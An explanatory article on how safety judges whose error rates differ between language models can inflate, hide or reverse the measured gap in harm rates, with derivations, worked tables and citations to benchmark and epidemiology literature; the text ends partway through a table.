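# How model-dependent judge error can inflate, mask or reverse safety differences between language models

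## What are harm rates, judge errors and model-dependent judge errors?

The harm rate of a language model is the share of its responses to a fixed set of prompts that careful human labellers would call harmful. Developers use harm rates to compare a new model with its predecessor, and benchmark organisations use them to rank models from different companies. The published rates usually come from a judge, which is a second language model or a trained classifier that labels each response harmful or not harmful. Judges make mistakes, and if a judge makes them at the same rates on every model, they distort the comparison in a predictable and fairly mild way. If the errors are model-dependent, meaning that their rates vary with which model wrote the response, the published gap between two models can be larger than the real one, disappear or reverse.

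Evaluators use judges because they have so many responses to assess. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 test prompts for each language it supports. An ensemble of evaluator models assesses the responses. Each additional model tested adds more than 24,000 responses per language. Academic studies also rely on judges. Every harmful response rate in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) came from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

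Developers compare their own releases in a similar way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure on challenging prompts is the safe completion rate, roughly one minus the harm rate, and a table compares Astra with earlier models. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare these scores directly with those in older cards, because its graders, policies and datasets change over time. The warning concerns judges that change between comparisons, but a fixed judge can also err differently on two models in the same table. This is harder to notice because the table looks the same whether or not it happens.

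### Measuring a judge against human labels

To measure a judge's accuracy, an evaluator has people label some of the same responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a large evaluation set with only judge labels and a smaller calibration set with both human and judge labels. The evaluator uses the calibration set to estimate two rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of truly harmless responses that the judge labels harmful. Many papers instead report the complements of these rates, which are the false-negative rate (1 − Se) and specificity (1 − f).

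*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) audits its judge against human annotators, who labeled 240 of 375 responses unsafe and 135 safe. The judge missed 19 of the 240 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 92.1% (221/240), and flagged 12 of the 135 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 8.9%.

A judge's false-negative rate is the share of harmful responses it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports rates of 9.6% and 3.7% for its judge, based on 270 responses labelled by two experts. But it divides both the 26 harmful responses that the judge missed and the 10 harmless ones that it flagged by all 270 responses. The paper also reports a precision (the share of flagged responses that humans called unsafe too) of 94.4%, which implies that the sample held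 roughly 195 harmful and 75 harmless responses. The judge's sensitivity is therefore about 87% and its false-positive rate about 13%, more than three times the reported figure.

Lowering a judge's threshold for the label "harmful" raises its sensitivity and usually its false-positive rate too. The MLCommons team designed its evaluators to minimise the "false-safe rate", which is 1 − Se, because safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe responses and the evaluator has to catch the few that occur (*AILuminate*, 2025). In the later jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to call safe responses unsafe, though this tuning may or may not have been the cause.

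### From the true harm rate to the observed one

Two hypothetical models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts. Careful human labellers would mark 12% of A's responses and 8% of B's as harmful. These are the true harm rates, π_A and π_B, so the true gap, D = π_A − π_B, is 4 percentage points. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would label model A's responses as follows.

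| Model A | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Truly harmless | 44 | 836 | 880 |
| Total | 152 | 848 | 1,000 |

The evaluator who has only the judge's labels sees 152 harmful responses, an observed harm rate (p) of 15.2%. That total has two parts. The 108 correct flags are Se times the 120 harmful responses, and the 44 false alarms are f times the 880 harmless ones. Dividing by 1,000 gives

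p = Se × π + f × (1 − π)

and collecting the terms in π gives

p = f + (Se − f) × π = f + Jπ.

Youden's index, J, is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, whose labels therefore carry no information about harm. Here J is 0.85, so a true harm rate of 12% gives an observed rate of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.152, as in the table. A model that never produced anything harmful would still have an observed rate of 5%, the false-positive rate, and each percentage point of true harm adds 0.85 points to that.

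In the split-image audit, J is 0.832 and the true rate is 0.64, so the formula predicts an observed rate of 62.1%. The judge flagged 233 of the 375 responses, which is also 62.1%. The two figures must match because the formula holds exactly when Se and f are calculated from the same responses that the judge counted. When an evaluator estimates Se and f from a sample, the formula holds within sampling error.

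Raw judge scores are therefore biased, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the direction of the bias in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count correct responses rather than harmful ones, but the algebra is identical. The observed rate is too high when π is below a turning point of f / (f + 1 − Se), and too low when π is above it. For the judge in the example, the turning point is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Both models' true rates are well below that, so the judge overstates the harm of both. Model A gives so many harmless responses that a 5% error rate on them produces 44 false alarms, against 12 misses. In the split-image audit, the turning point was about 53% and the true rate was 64%, which is why that judge slightly undercounted. Anyone who knows Se and f can solve the formula for π, as Lee and colleagues recommend, but using one pair of values for two models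 assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both.

### The baseline: the same error for both models

If the judge has the same error rates on model B, it flags 72 of the 80 harmful responses and wrongly flags 46 of the 920 harmless ones.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 108 | 72 | 36 |
| False alarms | 44 | 46 | −2 |
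| All flags | 152 | 118 | 34 |

The observed rates are 15.2% and 11.8%, and the observed gap is 3.4 points against a true gap of 4. The general result takes one line. Writing D* for the observed gap,

D* = p_A − p_B = (f + Jπ_A) − (f + Jπ_B) = J(π_A − π_B) = J × D.

The false-positive rate cancels, so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by J. The gap shrinks but keeps its sign as long as J is positive. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the same result as a proposition about successive versions of AI agents, with success in place of harm.

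Identical error rates still change the gap because the two models produce different proportions of harmful and harmless responses. Model B has more harmless responses for the judge to mislabel and fewer harmful ones for it to miss, so the judge overstates B's harm rate by 3.8 points and A's by only 3.2. This makes the measured gap 0.6 points smaller than the true gap.

A much worse judge, with sensitivity 0.70 and false-positive rate 0.30, has a J of 0.40. It would report 34.8% for A and 33.2% for B. Both rates are far too high, but the order is right. The order is hard to detect, though, because the 1.6-point gap is less than one standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 1,000 responses. At J = 0, both models have a reported rate of f, so the gap is zero. If J were negative, the judge would flag harmless responses more often than harmful ones, and the order would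 reverse.

Judge errors distort ratios more than differences. Model A's true harm rate is 50% higher than B's, but its observed rate is only 29% higher. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation*, a paper on medical record matching, gives a worked example with the same error rates, in which true event rates of 10% and 5% produce an observed ratio of 1.46 instead of 2.

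Epidemiologists call this baseline nondifferential misclassification. For a health outcome, the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes it as an equal chance of misclassification in exposed and unexposed people. In a model comparison, the exposure corresponds to which model wrote the response.

### Error that depends on the model

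Judge error is model-dependent when sensitivity or the false-positive rate differs with the model that wrote the response. The epidemiological name is differential misclassification. Each model then needs its own values,

p_A = f_A + J_A π_A and p_B = f_B + J_B π_B,

and the false-positive rates no longer cancel. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls model comparison more fragile than scoring a single model for this sort of reason: what an evaluator assumes about the judge may not hold equally well for every model.

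Suppose model A tends to open with a warning. When a user asks for a phishing email, A writes two sentences about the damage fraud does, then writes the email. Model B just writes the email. A human labeller calls both responses harmful. A judge that relies heavily on the opening lines may mistake A's response for a refusal and flag only B's. Over many prompts, Se_A falls below Se_B, even though the judge and its instructions are the same for both models.

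Some evidence suggests that judges behave like this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes of style can substantially raise a judge's false-negative rate, and *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measured the error rates of four open-source safety judges across different styles. Outside safety, Li found that a judge of customer-service agents penalised a procedural habit that does not affect the benchmark's reward.

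A single accuracy figure for the judge does not show whether its error rates differ between models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer on 288 responses spread evenly over six prompt conditions. Pooled F1, a common summary of precision and sensitivity, was 0.916, but the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one condition to 33.3% under another. This evidence is limited because Crayton compared prompts, not models, and the reference labels came from another language model. The lowest and highest rates also rest on so few responses (1 of 38 and 7 of 21) that a test across the six conditions could not rule out equal rates. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the rates truly differed, but they show that a high pooled score is compatible with large differences in false-positive rates.

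### Assumptions behind the algebra

Labels are binary, so when a judge scores on a scale, as some do, the evaluator picks a cut-off to turn scores into labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for instance, reports its evaluator's error rates at a rubric threshold of 0.5. Such a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are specific to the chosen cut-off, and moving it generally changes both.

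Human labels count as the truth here, as they do for Lee and colleagues, who assume that annotators agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. In practice, annotators disagree: the two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If human labellers were also lenient towards responses that open with a caution, comparing the judge's labels with theirs would not reveal the judge's leniency, and the "true" harm rate would be too low.

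Each error rate is an average over one model's responses to one prompt set, so it can differ between models even when the judge treats their responses alike. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses about violence and 60% of harmful responses about fraud, whichever model wrote them. Of A's 120 harmful responses, 90 concern fraud and 30 violence, so the judge catches 54 + 27 = 81 and Se_A is 67.5%. Of B's 80, 20 concern fraud and 60 violence, so it catches 12 + 54 = 66 and Se_B is 82.5%. The judge's error is therefore model-dependent in the sense defined above, because p = f + Jπ uses these averages. Li distinguishes between an error that is the same for every version of an agent on each task and one that is the same on average, and either can hold without the other.

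For the same reason, a judge's error rates on one prompt set are a poor guide to its error rates on another. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on the balanced sample and 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to over-represent difficult cases. A judge's published accuracy on other prompts, or on other models' responses, is weak evidence about Se and f for the two models being compared.

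## How does judge error enter the gap between two observed harm rates?

When a judge's error rates differ between two models, the observed gap is the sum of a shrunken version of the true gap and a shift that comes only from the difference in error rates. Both parts follow from the formula for a single observed rate, p = f + Jπ, with each model given its own f and J. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives

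D* = (f_A − f_B) + (J_A π_A − J_B π_B).

Both J and π differ between the models, so the last bracket mixes the judge's behaviour with the models' behaviour. Averages separate them. Let J̄ be the average of J_A and J_B, and π̄ the average of π_A and π_B. Then

J_A π_A − J_B π_B = J̄ (π_A − π_B) + π̄ (J_A − J_B).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms J_A π_B and J_B π_A cancel. Youden's index is Se − f, so J_A − J_B equals (Se_A − Se_B) − (f_A − f_B), and substituting that gives

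D* = J̄ × D + π̄ (Se_A − Se_B) − π̄ (f_A − f_B) + (f_A − f_B).

The false-positive difference appears once in full and once with a weight of −π̄, which leaves a weight of 1 − π̄. The result is

D* = J̄ × D + S, where S = π̄ (Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − π̄) (f_A − f_B).

No step uses an approximation, so the identity is exact for any harm rates and any error rates.

S is the error-difference term. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, S is zero and the observed gap is J × D, as in the baseline case. If the models are equally harmful, D is zero and the observed gap is S. Adding prompts of the same kind reduces sampling noise but does not change S.

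Epidemiologists knew the S = 0 case long before anyone used language models as judges. In 1968, Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, gave the formula for disease rates in two populations and credited it to a 1956 paper by Rubin and colleagues. They assumed that the error rates for disease were the same in both populations, and they found it reassuring that such errors never make an observed difference larger than the real one. They showed that this still holds when researchers also put some people in the wrong population. This second error is rare in model comparisons because the evaluator knows which model wrote each response. When S is not zero, however, the observed difference can be larger than the real one.

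### A worked example

Models A and B again answer 1,000 prompts, with true harm rates of 12% and 8%. Suppose A discusses dangers at length in everything it writes. Its harmful responses look more like refusals, so the judge flags 85% of them, compared with 92.5% of B's. Its harmless responses contain more alarming words, so the judge flags 5% of them, compared with 2.5% of B's.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B | Difference |
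|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 102 | 74 | 28 |
| False alarms | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| All flags | 146 | 97 | 49 |

Counted directly, the observed rates are 14.6% and 9.7%, and the gap is 4.9 points. For the formula, J_A is 0.80 and J_B is 0.90, so J̄ is 0.85 and J̄ × D is 3.4 points. The average harm rate is 10%, which gives

S = 0.10 × (−7.5) + 0.90 × 2.5 = −0.75 + 2.25 = 1.5 points.

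The sum is 4.9 points, as expected. The observed gap was only 3.4 points with the baseline judge, which also had a J of 0.85, so the other 1.5 points come from the unequal error rates. If both models had a true harm rate of 10%, the observed rates with this judge would be 13.0% for A and 11.5% for B, and the 1.5-point gap would come entirely from the unequal error rates.

### Why false alarms usually weigh more

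The judge's sensitivity matters only for harmful responses and its false-positive rate only for harmless ones, so a difference between models in either rate affects the gap in proportion to the number of responses it applies to. At an average harm rate π̄ of 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 responses are harmful and 900 are harmless, so a one-point difference in false-positive rate moves the gap as much as a nine-point difference in sensitivity. In general, this ratio is (1 − π̄)/π̄.

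| Average harm rate | Shift per point of sensitivity difference | Shift per point of false-positive difference | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.99 points | 99 |
| 10% | 0.10 points | 0.90 points | 9 |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 0.50 points | 1 |

At an average harm rate of 1%, a judge that caught all of one model's harmful responses and none of the other's would contribute only one point to S through sensitivity. A false-positive difference of just over one point would contribute as much. Above 50%, a sensitivity difference matters more than a false-positive difference of the same size. If two models had an average harm rate of 64%, the true rate in the split-image audit, one point of sensitivity difference would contribute as much as about 1.8 points of false-positive difference.

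Goldberg (1975) reached a matching conclusion from medical screening. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions*, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, examined how realistic levels of misclassification bias that difference and the relative odds. Most of the bias came from the false-positive rates, particularly the difference between them in the two samples. The weights in S make this expected when the condition is rare, as it is in much screening. Goldberg also noted that the error rates of screening techniques follow no simple general model and violate the assumptions analysts usually make. Li and Crayton credit Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977) with the general algebra of differential misclassification.

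Tuning a safety benchmark's judge to miss as little harm as possible, as the MLCommons team did, makes sense for finding the few unsafe responses. But because unsafe responses are rare, false alarms are a bigger worry than missed harm when comparing two models, and this tuning can cause more false alarms. The extra false alarms could fall unevenly on the two models, though whether they do has to be measured.

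Which kind of error contributes more in a given comparison depends on the sizes of the differences as well as the exchange rate. If a judge flags 3% of one model's harmless responses, its false-positive rate on another model can be at most three points lower, but its sensitivity to the two models' harmful responses can differ by much more. At an average harm rate of 10%, a 30-point sensitivity difference contributes three points to S, slightly more than a three-point false-positive difference contributes.

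The factor of nine assumes that J̄ stays fixed. If only A's error rates change, J̄ changes with them, and the exchange rate becomes the one at A's own harm rate, 0.88/0.12 or about 7.3. If only B's error rates change, it is 11.5. The identity accounts for this, but the factor of nine is only approximate when the two harm rates differ.

### Other ways to divide the same gap

Li divides the gap differently because the comparison is between an old and a new version of an agent. Li multiplies the true gap by the old version's J and weights the error differences by the new version's true rate. In the worked example, if B is the old version and A the new one, the shrunken true gap is 3.6 points and the error difference is 1.3 points. If A is the old version, the sizes are 3.2 and 1.7 points. Averaging the two cases gives 3.4 and 1.5 points.

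All three add up to 4.9. How much of a gap an evaluator attributes to unequal error therefore depends partly on convention, so any report of S should include its definition. Averages suit a comparison between two companies' models, where neither is the natural reference, because swapping the labels A and B changes only the sign of each part.

Crayton skips the division and works with the total distortion, D* − D. For each model, one subtracts the judge's misses from its false alarms. In the example, this gives 44 − 18 = 26 for A and 23 − 6 = 17 for B. The difference of nine responses per 1,000 is the 0.9 points by which the observed gap exceeds the true one. This version is the easiest to compute from a table of audited responses, but it combines two effects that work in opposite directions here, because shrinkage takes 0.6 points off the gap and S adds 1.5.

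### A nonzero S without unequal treatment

In the earlier fraud and violence example, the judge treated both models' responses alike, yet its sensitivity was 67.5% on A and 82.5% on B. Suppose its false-positive rate is 5% everywhere. Then J̄ is 0.70, and the observed gap is

D* = 0.70 × 4 + 0.10 × (−15) = 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 points.

The same number can be calculated from the prompts using a result from Li. If a judge's error rates on each task are the same for both versions of an agent, then on average only the tasks where the versions' true outcomes differ contribute to the observed gap, each in proportion to the judge's J on that task. Here A has 70 more harmful responses than B on fraud, where a sensitivity of 60% makes J 0.55, and 30 fewer on violence, where a sensitivity of 90% makes J 0.85. The expected difference in flags is 70 × 0.55 − 30 × 0.85 = 13 per 1,000, or 1.3 points.

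Li distinguishes this kind of error, a task-mix component, from an agent-specific component, which could arise if a judge reacts to one model's style. The distinction matters for repairing the judge, but the published gap is equally wrong in both cases.

### An accurate gap from an inaccurate judge

In the worked example, the sensitivity part of S was negative and the false-positive part was positive, so they partly offset each other. Making the judge worse at catching A's harm increases the offset. The table varies only the judge's sensitivity on A. All the other columns are in percentage points, and the true gap is 4 throughout.

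| Sensitivity on A | Sensitivity part of S | False-positive part of S | S | J̄ × D | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −0.75 | +2.25 | 1.50 | 3.40 | 4.9 |
| 77.5% | −1.50 | +2.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4.0 |
| 70% | −2.25 | +2.25 | 0 | 3.10 | 3.1 |

At 70%, the two parts of S cancel. The observed gap is the same as a judge with equal error rates for both models and a J of 0.775 would produce, even though the actual judge misses 30% of A's harmful responses and only 7.5% of B's, and flags A's harmless responses at twice the rate of B's.

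At 77.5%, the observed gap equals the true gap. The parts of S do not fully cancel, and the remaining 0.75 points happen to offset the shrinkage. In general, the observed gap equals the true one when S = (1 − J̄) × D. The individual rates are still wrong, at 13.7% and 9.7% instead of 12% and 8%. An evaluator who checked only whether the judge reproduced the human-labelled gap would pass the judge.

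Whether these errors cancel depends on the harm rate. Suppose the judge with 70% sensitivity on A keeps all its error rates on a milder prompt set, where the models' average harm rate is 2%. The sensitivity part shrinks to −0.45 points, the false-positive part rises to 2.45, and S is 2 points. On a harsher set with an average of 30%, S is −5 points. The judge's errors cancel at 10%, but they would favour B on the milder prompts and A on the harsher ones.

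*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case close to this, in a comparison of two small models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges labelled whether reasoning led to the correct answer, so correctness replaces harm in the formulas. On the engineering questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 39.1% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 37.9%. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the reported figures were 24.2% and 23.0%. Both are about 15 points too low, but the reported gap is 1.2 points, the same as the true one, which the paper attributes to luck.

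The paper's estimated error rates suggest that the luck came from two parts of S nearly cancelling. The judge's sensitivity was 47.5% on Gemma 3 and 51.2% on Qwen 2.5, and its false-positive rates were 10.9% and 8.5%. With weights from the true accuracies, the sensitivity part of S is about −1.4 points and the false-positive part about +1.5. Neither difference in error rates is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the judge's errors may instead have been about equal on the two models. Shrinkage had little effect either way, because the true gap was so small.

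When Mistral Large judged the same two models on the same subject, the two parts of S had the same sign. Its sensitivity was 70.5% on Gemma 3 and 65.0% on Qwen 2.5, and its false-positive rates were 36.3% and 20.4%. S was about 12 points, nearly 10 from false positives. The true gap was still about one point, but the reported gap was 9.3 points. The reported gap differs from the formula's prediction because the paper estimated the error rates on a separate set of questions.

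## When does judge error enlarge a true gap or create a false one?

Judge error enlarges a true gap when the error-difference term, S, more than replaces what shrinkage removes. The observed gap is D* = J̄ × D + S, and D is positive because A is the more harmful model. The observed gap is therefore larger than the true one when J̄ × D + S > D, which rearranges to

S > (1 − J̄) × D.

The right-hand side is the part of the true gap lost to shrinkage. With a J̄ of 0.85 and a true gap of 4 points, the loss is 0.6 points, so any S above 0.6 points inflates the gap. S is positive when the judge, on balance, flags A's responses more readily than B's. Even then, if S is below 0.6 points, the observed gap is smaller than the true gap.

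### Inflation without false alarms

Suppose a judge never flags a harmless response but catches 90% of model A's harmful responses and only 60% of model B's, perhaps because it often misses harmful content written in B's dry technical style.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Missed | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Flagged | 108 | 48 | 60 |

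The observed rates are 10.8% and 4.8%. Both are below the true rates, but the observed gap is 6 points and the true gap is 4. Because J̄ is 0.75, shrinkage removes 1 point from the true gap, and S then adds 0.10 × 30 = 3 points.

When the judge raises no false alarms, it enlarges the gap only if it misses more harmful responses from B than from A. It misses 12 of A's, which would be 15% of B's 80, so it inflates the gap only when its sensitivity on B is below 85%. At 87.5%, it would miss 10 of B's harmful responses and the measured gap would be 3.8 points, slightly below the true gap.

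A common kind of audit, rechecking only the flagged responses, would miss this error because all 156 are truly harmful. Limoncella, Grilli and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing bias due to measurement error of an outcome with unknown sensitivity*, similarly note that validation of medical databases often covers only the cases the database identified, because estimating sensitivity for a rare event takes a large sample. In the example, 100 randomly chosen unflagged responses would contain about three missed harmful ones from B and about one from A, too few to tell the models apart.

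Limoncella and colleagues also explain how sensitivity can be higher in the group where doctors already expect the outcome. Angioedema, a type of swelling, is a known side effect of ACE inhibitors, which are blood pressure drugs. Doctors are more likely to record angioedema for patients who take these drugs, and general hypersensitivity for other patients with the same symptoms. A researcher who counted only angioedema diagnoses would tend to overstate the drugs' effect.

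### How little unequal error is enough

A small change to the baseline judge would offset the 0.6 points that shrinkage removes. Sensitivity on A could rise from 90% to 95% with nothing else changed, or the false-positive rate on A could rise from 5% to just under 5.7%, which is six more false alarms among A's 880 harmless responses. An evaluator who estimated each model's false-positive rate from 200 harmless responses could not detect that second change, because the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about 2.2 points.

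Approximately equal error rates therefore do not guarantee that the observed gap underestimates the true one. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples from epidemiology and advises researchers not to assume exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts of the study.

A more accurate judge does not necessarily solve the problem. A high J̄ means less shrinkage, so a smaller S is enough to inflate the gap. Suppose a judge catches every harmful response from both models and never flags B's harmless responses, but flags 10% of A's. J̄ is 0.95, which most evaluators would consider excellent. The observed rates are 20.8% for A and 8% for B, a gap of 12.8 points, which is more than three times the true gap of 4 points. Greater accuracy limits how large S can be, but the limit can still be high compared with the true gap.

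Inflation also occurs in practice. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared AI agents with and without memory, and the increase in harm was 11 points according to human labels and 20 according to the judge.

### False gaps between equally harmful models

When the true gap is zero, the observed gap equals S. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 8% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its false-positive rate is 5% on A and 2% on B. Per 1,000 responses, the judge correctly flags 72 harmful responses from each model. It also wrongly flags 46 harmless responses from A and about 18 from B. The observed rates are 11.8% for A and 9.0% for B, so A appears about 30% more harmful than B.

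A significance test would not reliably reveal that the gap is false. With 1,000 independent responses from each model, the false gap of 2.8 points is about two standard errors, which is borderline at the usual 5% level. With 24,000 responses from each, roughly the size of AILuminate's prompt set in one language, the same gap is about ten standard errors, because extra prompts reduce the noise but not S.

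A false gap can also appear when J is identical for the two models. Suppose the judge flags A more readily, with a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 6%, against 90% and 3% for B. J is 0.87 for both. If both true harm rates are 8%, the observed rates are 13.0% and 10.0%. The gap would be three points at any shared harm rate, because the judge flags an extra 3% of both A's harmful responses and its harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proposes the difference in J between models as a warning sign, but also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity. In this example the difference in J is zero, so only the separate rates would reveal the problem.

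The same paper compares two real models that nearly tie, measuring correct answers instead of harmful ones. On the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was right 73.8% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 73.5%. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Gemma 3 appeared to be 3.8 points behind, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.0 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, it appeared to be 4.6 points behind, and the interval also excluded zero. The difference in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero for either judge.

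The estimated error rates for the judge Gemma 4 31B roughly account for its result. Its sensitivity was 87.8% on Gemma 3 and 91.9% on Qwen 2.5, and its false-positive rates were 23.6% and 24.8%. These rates give an S of about −3.3 points, nearly all of it from the difference in sensitivity, because most of the answers were correct. That four-point difference was not quite statistically significant, so an evaluator could have checked this judge's error rates on both models, found no significant difference, and still published a false ranking.

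Judges that raise many false alarms can create a larger false gap. The evaluator ensemble in the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues called 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If, hypothetically, its false-positive rate were 40% on one model and 36% on another, and both had a true harm rate of 10%, the ensemble would create a gap of 3.6 points. Maple and colleagues consider the ensemble stable enough to grade systems relative to each other, but they acknowledge that its error may vary between the systems tested and may not cancel in every comparison.

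### Why close comparisons are the most exposed

Shrinkage is proportional to the true gap, but S depends on the judge's error rates and the average harm rate. As two models get closer, the loss from shrinkage falls towards zero while S stays the same. The inflation condition can be rewritten as

D < S / (1 − J̄),

so for a given positive S, the judge inflates every true gap below a certain size. The judge in the earlier worked example, with a J̄ of 0.85 and an S of 1.5 points at an average harm rate of 10%, inflates all gaps below 10 points.

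| True gap (points) | J̄ × D | S | Observed gap | Observed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 0.93 |

The same judge more than doubles a one-point gap and slightly understates a 20-point gap. Checking it on two models with very different harm rates would therefore provide little evidence of how it performs on two models with similar rates.

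Judge error may differ less between closely related models. Two versions of the same model may write similarly, in which case the judge may treat them similarly and S may be small too. But a developer who retrains a model to be safer often changes how it refuses and how many warnings it gives, and a judge may react to those features. Models from different companies can write very differently even when their leaderboard scores are close.

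### When the difference and the ratio disagree

Evaluators sometimes report the ratio of two models' harm rates instead of the difference. The same judge error can make the difference too large and the ratio too small. If models A and B have true harm rates of 10% and 5%, and the judge catches all harmful responses but has a false-positive rate of 3.5% on A and 2% on B, the observed harm rates are 13.15% and 6.9%. The observed difference is 6.25 percentage points instead of 5, while the observed ratio is 1.91 instead of 2.

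False alarms add 3.15 points to A's rate and 1.9 to B's, so the difference between them grows. But relative to the true rates, they add 31.5% to A's and 38% to B's, so the ratio of A's rate to B's falls. With B's false-positive rate fixed at 2%, any false-positive rate on A between about 2.1% and 4.2% would increase the difference while lowering the ratio.

Missed harm can produce the opposite disagreement, as the second row below shows. The true values are in brackets.

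| True rates (A, B) | Sensitivity (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) | Observed rates (A, B) | Difference, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, 8% | 90%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 10.8%, 4.8% | 6.0 (4) | 2.25 (1.5) |
| 12%, 8% | 90%, 87.5% | 0%, 0% | 10.8%, 7.0% | 3.8 (4) | 1.54 (1.5) |
| 12%, 8% | 90%, 90% | 5%, 5% | 15.2%, 11.8% | 3.4 (4) | 1.29 (1.5) |
| 10%, 5% | 100%, 100% | 3.5%, 2% | 13.15%, 6.9% | 6.25 (5) | 1.91 (2) |

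If a judge raises no false alarms and has the same sensitivity on both models, the measured difference between their harm rates is too small, but the measured ratio is correct. Limoncella and colleagues note that guidelines for database studies recommend indicators with few false positives for this reason. In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, even a 1% false-positive rate always biased the estimated odds ratio towards no effect, whichever group had the higher sensitivity. A safety judge tuned to miss little harm can have a far higher false-positive rate. If the jailbreak ensemble's published error rates applied equally to two models with harm rates of 12% and 8%, the measured ratio would be 1.04 instead of 1.5.

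Ratios do have one advantage, which is a simple limit on how far unequal error can inflate them. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove that if A is at least as harmful as B,

π_A / π_B ≥ (p_A / p_B) ÷ the larger of Se_A / Se_B and f_A / f_B.

The table's first row has no false alarms, so only the sensitivity ratio distorts the observed ratio. Dividing the observed ratio of 2.25 by the sensitivity ratio of 1.5 gives a true ratio of 1.5.

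When two models are equally harmful, the observed ratio of A's flag rate to B's is a weighted average of the judge's sensitivity ratio and its false-positive ratio, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The weights are the shares of B's flags that are correct and false. Judge error alone can therefore produce an observed ratio of 1.31, as in the tie at 8%, only if the judge's sensitivity or its false-positive rate is at least 1.31 times as high on A as on B. In that example, the false-positive rate was 2.5 times as high on A.

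VanderWeele and Li note that this requirement is weak for small effects, since an error ratio of 1.1 can be enough to explain away an observed ratio of 1.1. An error ratio of that size is not always enough, however. If sensitivity is the same on both models, the false-positive ratio has to be larger than the observed ratio, because false positives are only some of the flags. The limit can also be very loose for accurate judges, whose false-positive rates are low but may still differ by a large factor. For example, a judge with perfect sensitivity and false-positive rates of 1.5% and 0.5% has a false-positive ratio of 3, but if both models have a true harm rate of 10%, it would report a ratio of only 1.09.

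## When does a true gap vanish or change sign?

A true gap disappears from the results when the judge is more lenient towards model A, the more harmful model, by just enough to cancel what shrinkage leaves of the gap. If the judge is more lenient still, model B looks more harmful. With D and J̄ both positive, the observed gap, D* = J̄ × D + S, is zero when

S = −J̄ × D

and negative when S is lower. A reversed gap can even be larger in size than the true one. This happens when D* is below −D, which rearranges to

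S < −(1 + J̄) × D.

The table combines these thresholds with the one for inflation. Its last column uses a J̄ of 0.85 and a true gap of 4 points.

| Error-difference term, S | Observed gap | Outcome | S in the example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above (1 − J̄)D | Above D | Inflated | Above 0.6 |
| Equal to (1 − J̄)D | D | Correct | 0.6 |
| Between −J̄D and (1 − J̄)D | Between 0 and D | Right order, gap too small | −3.4 to 0.6 |
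| Equal to −J̄D | 0 | Vanished | −3.4 |
| From −(1 + J̄)D up to −J̄D | From −D up to 0 | Reversed, no larger than the true gap | −7.4 to −3.4 |
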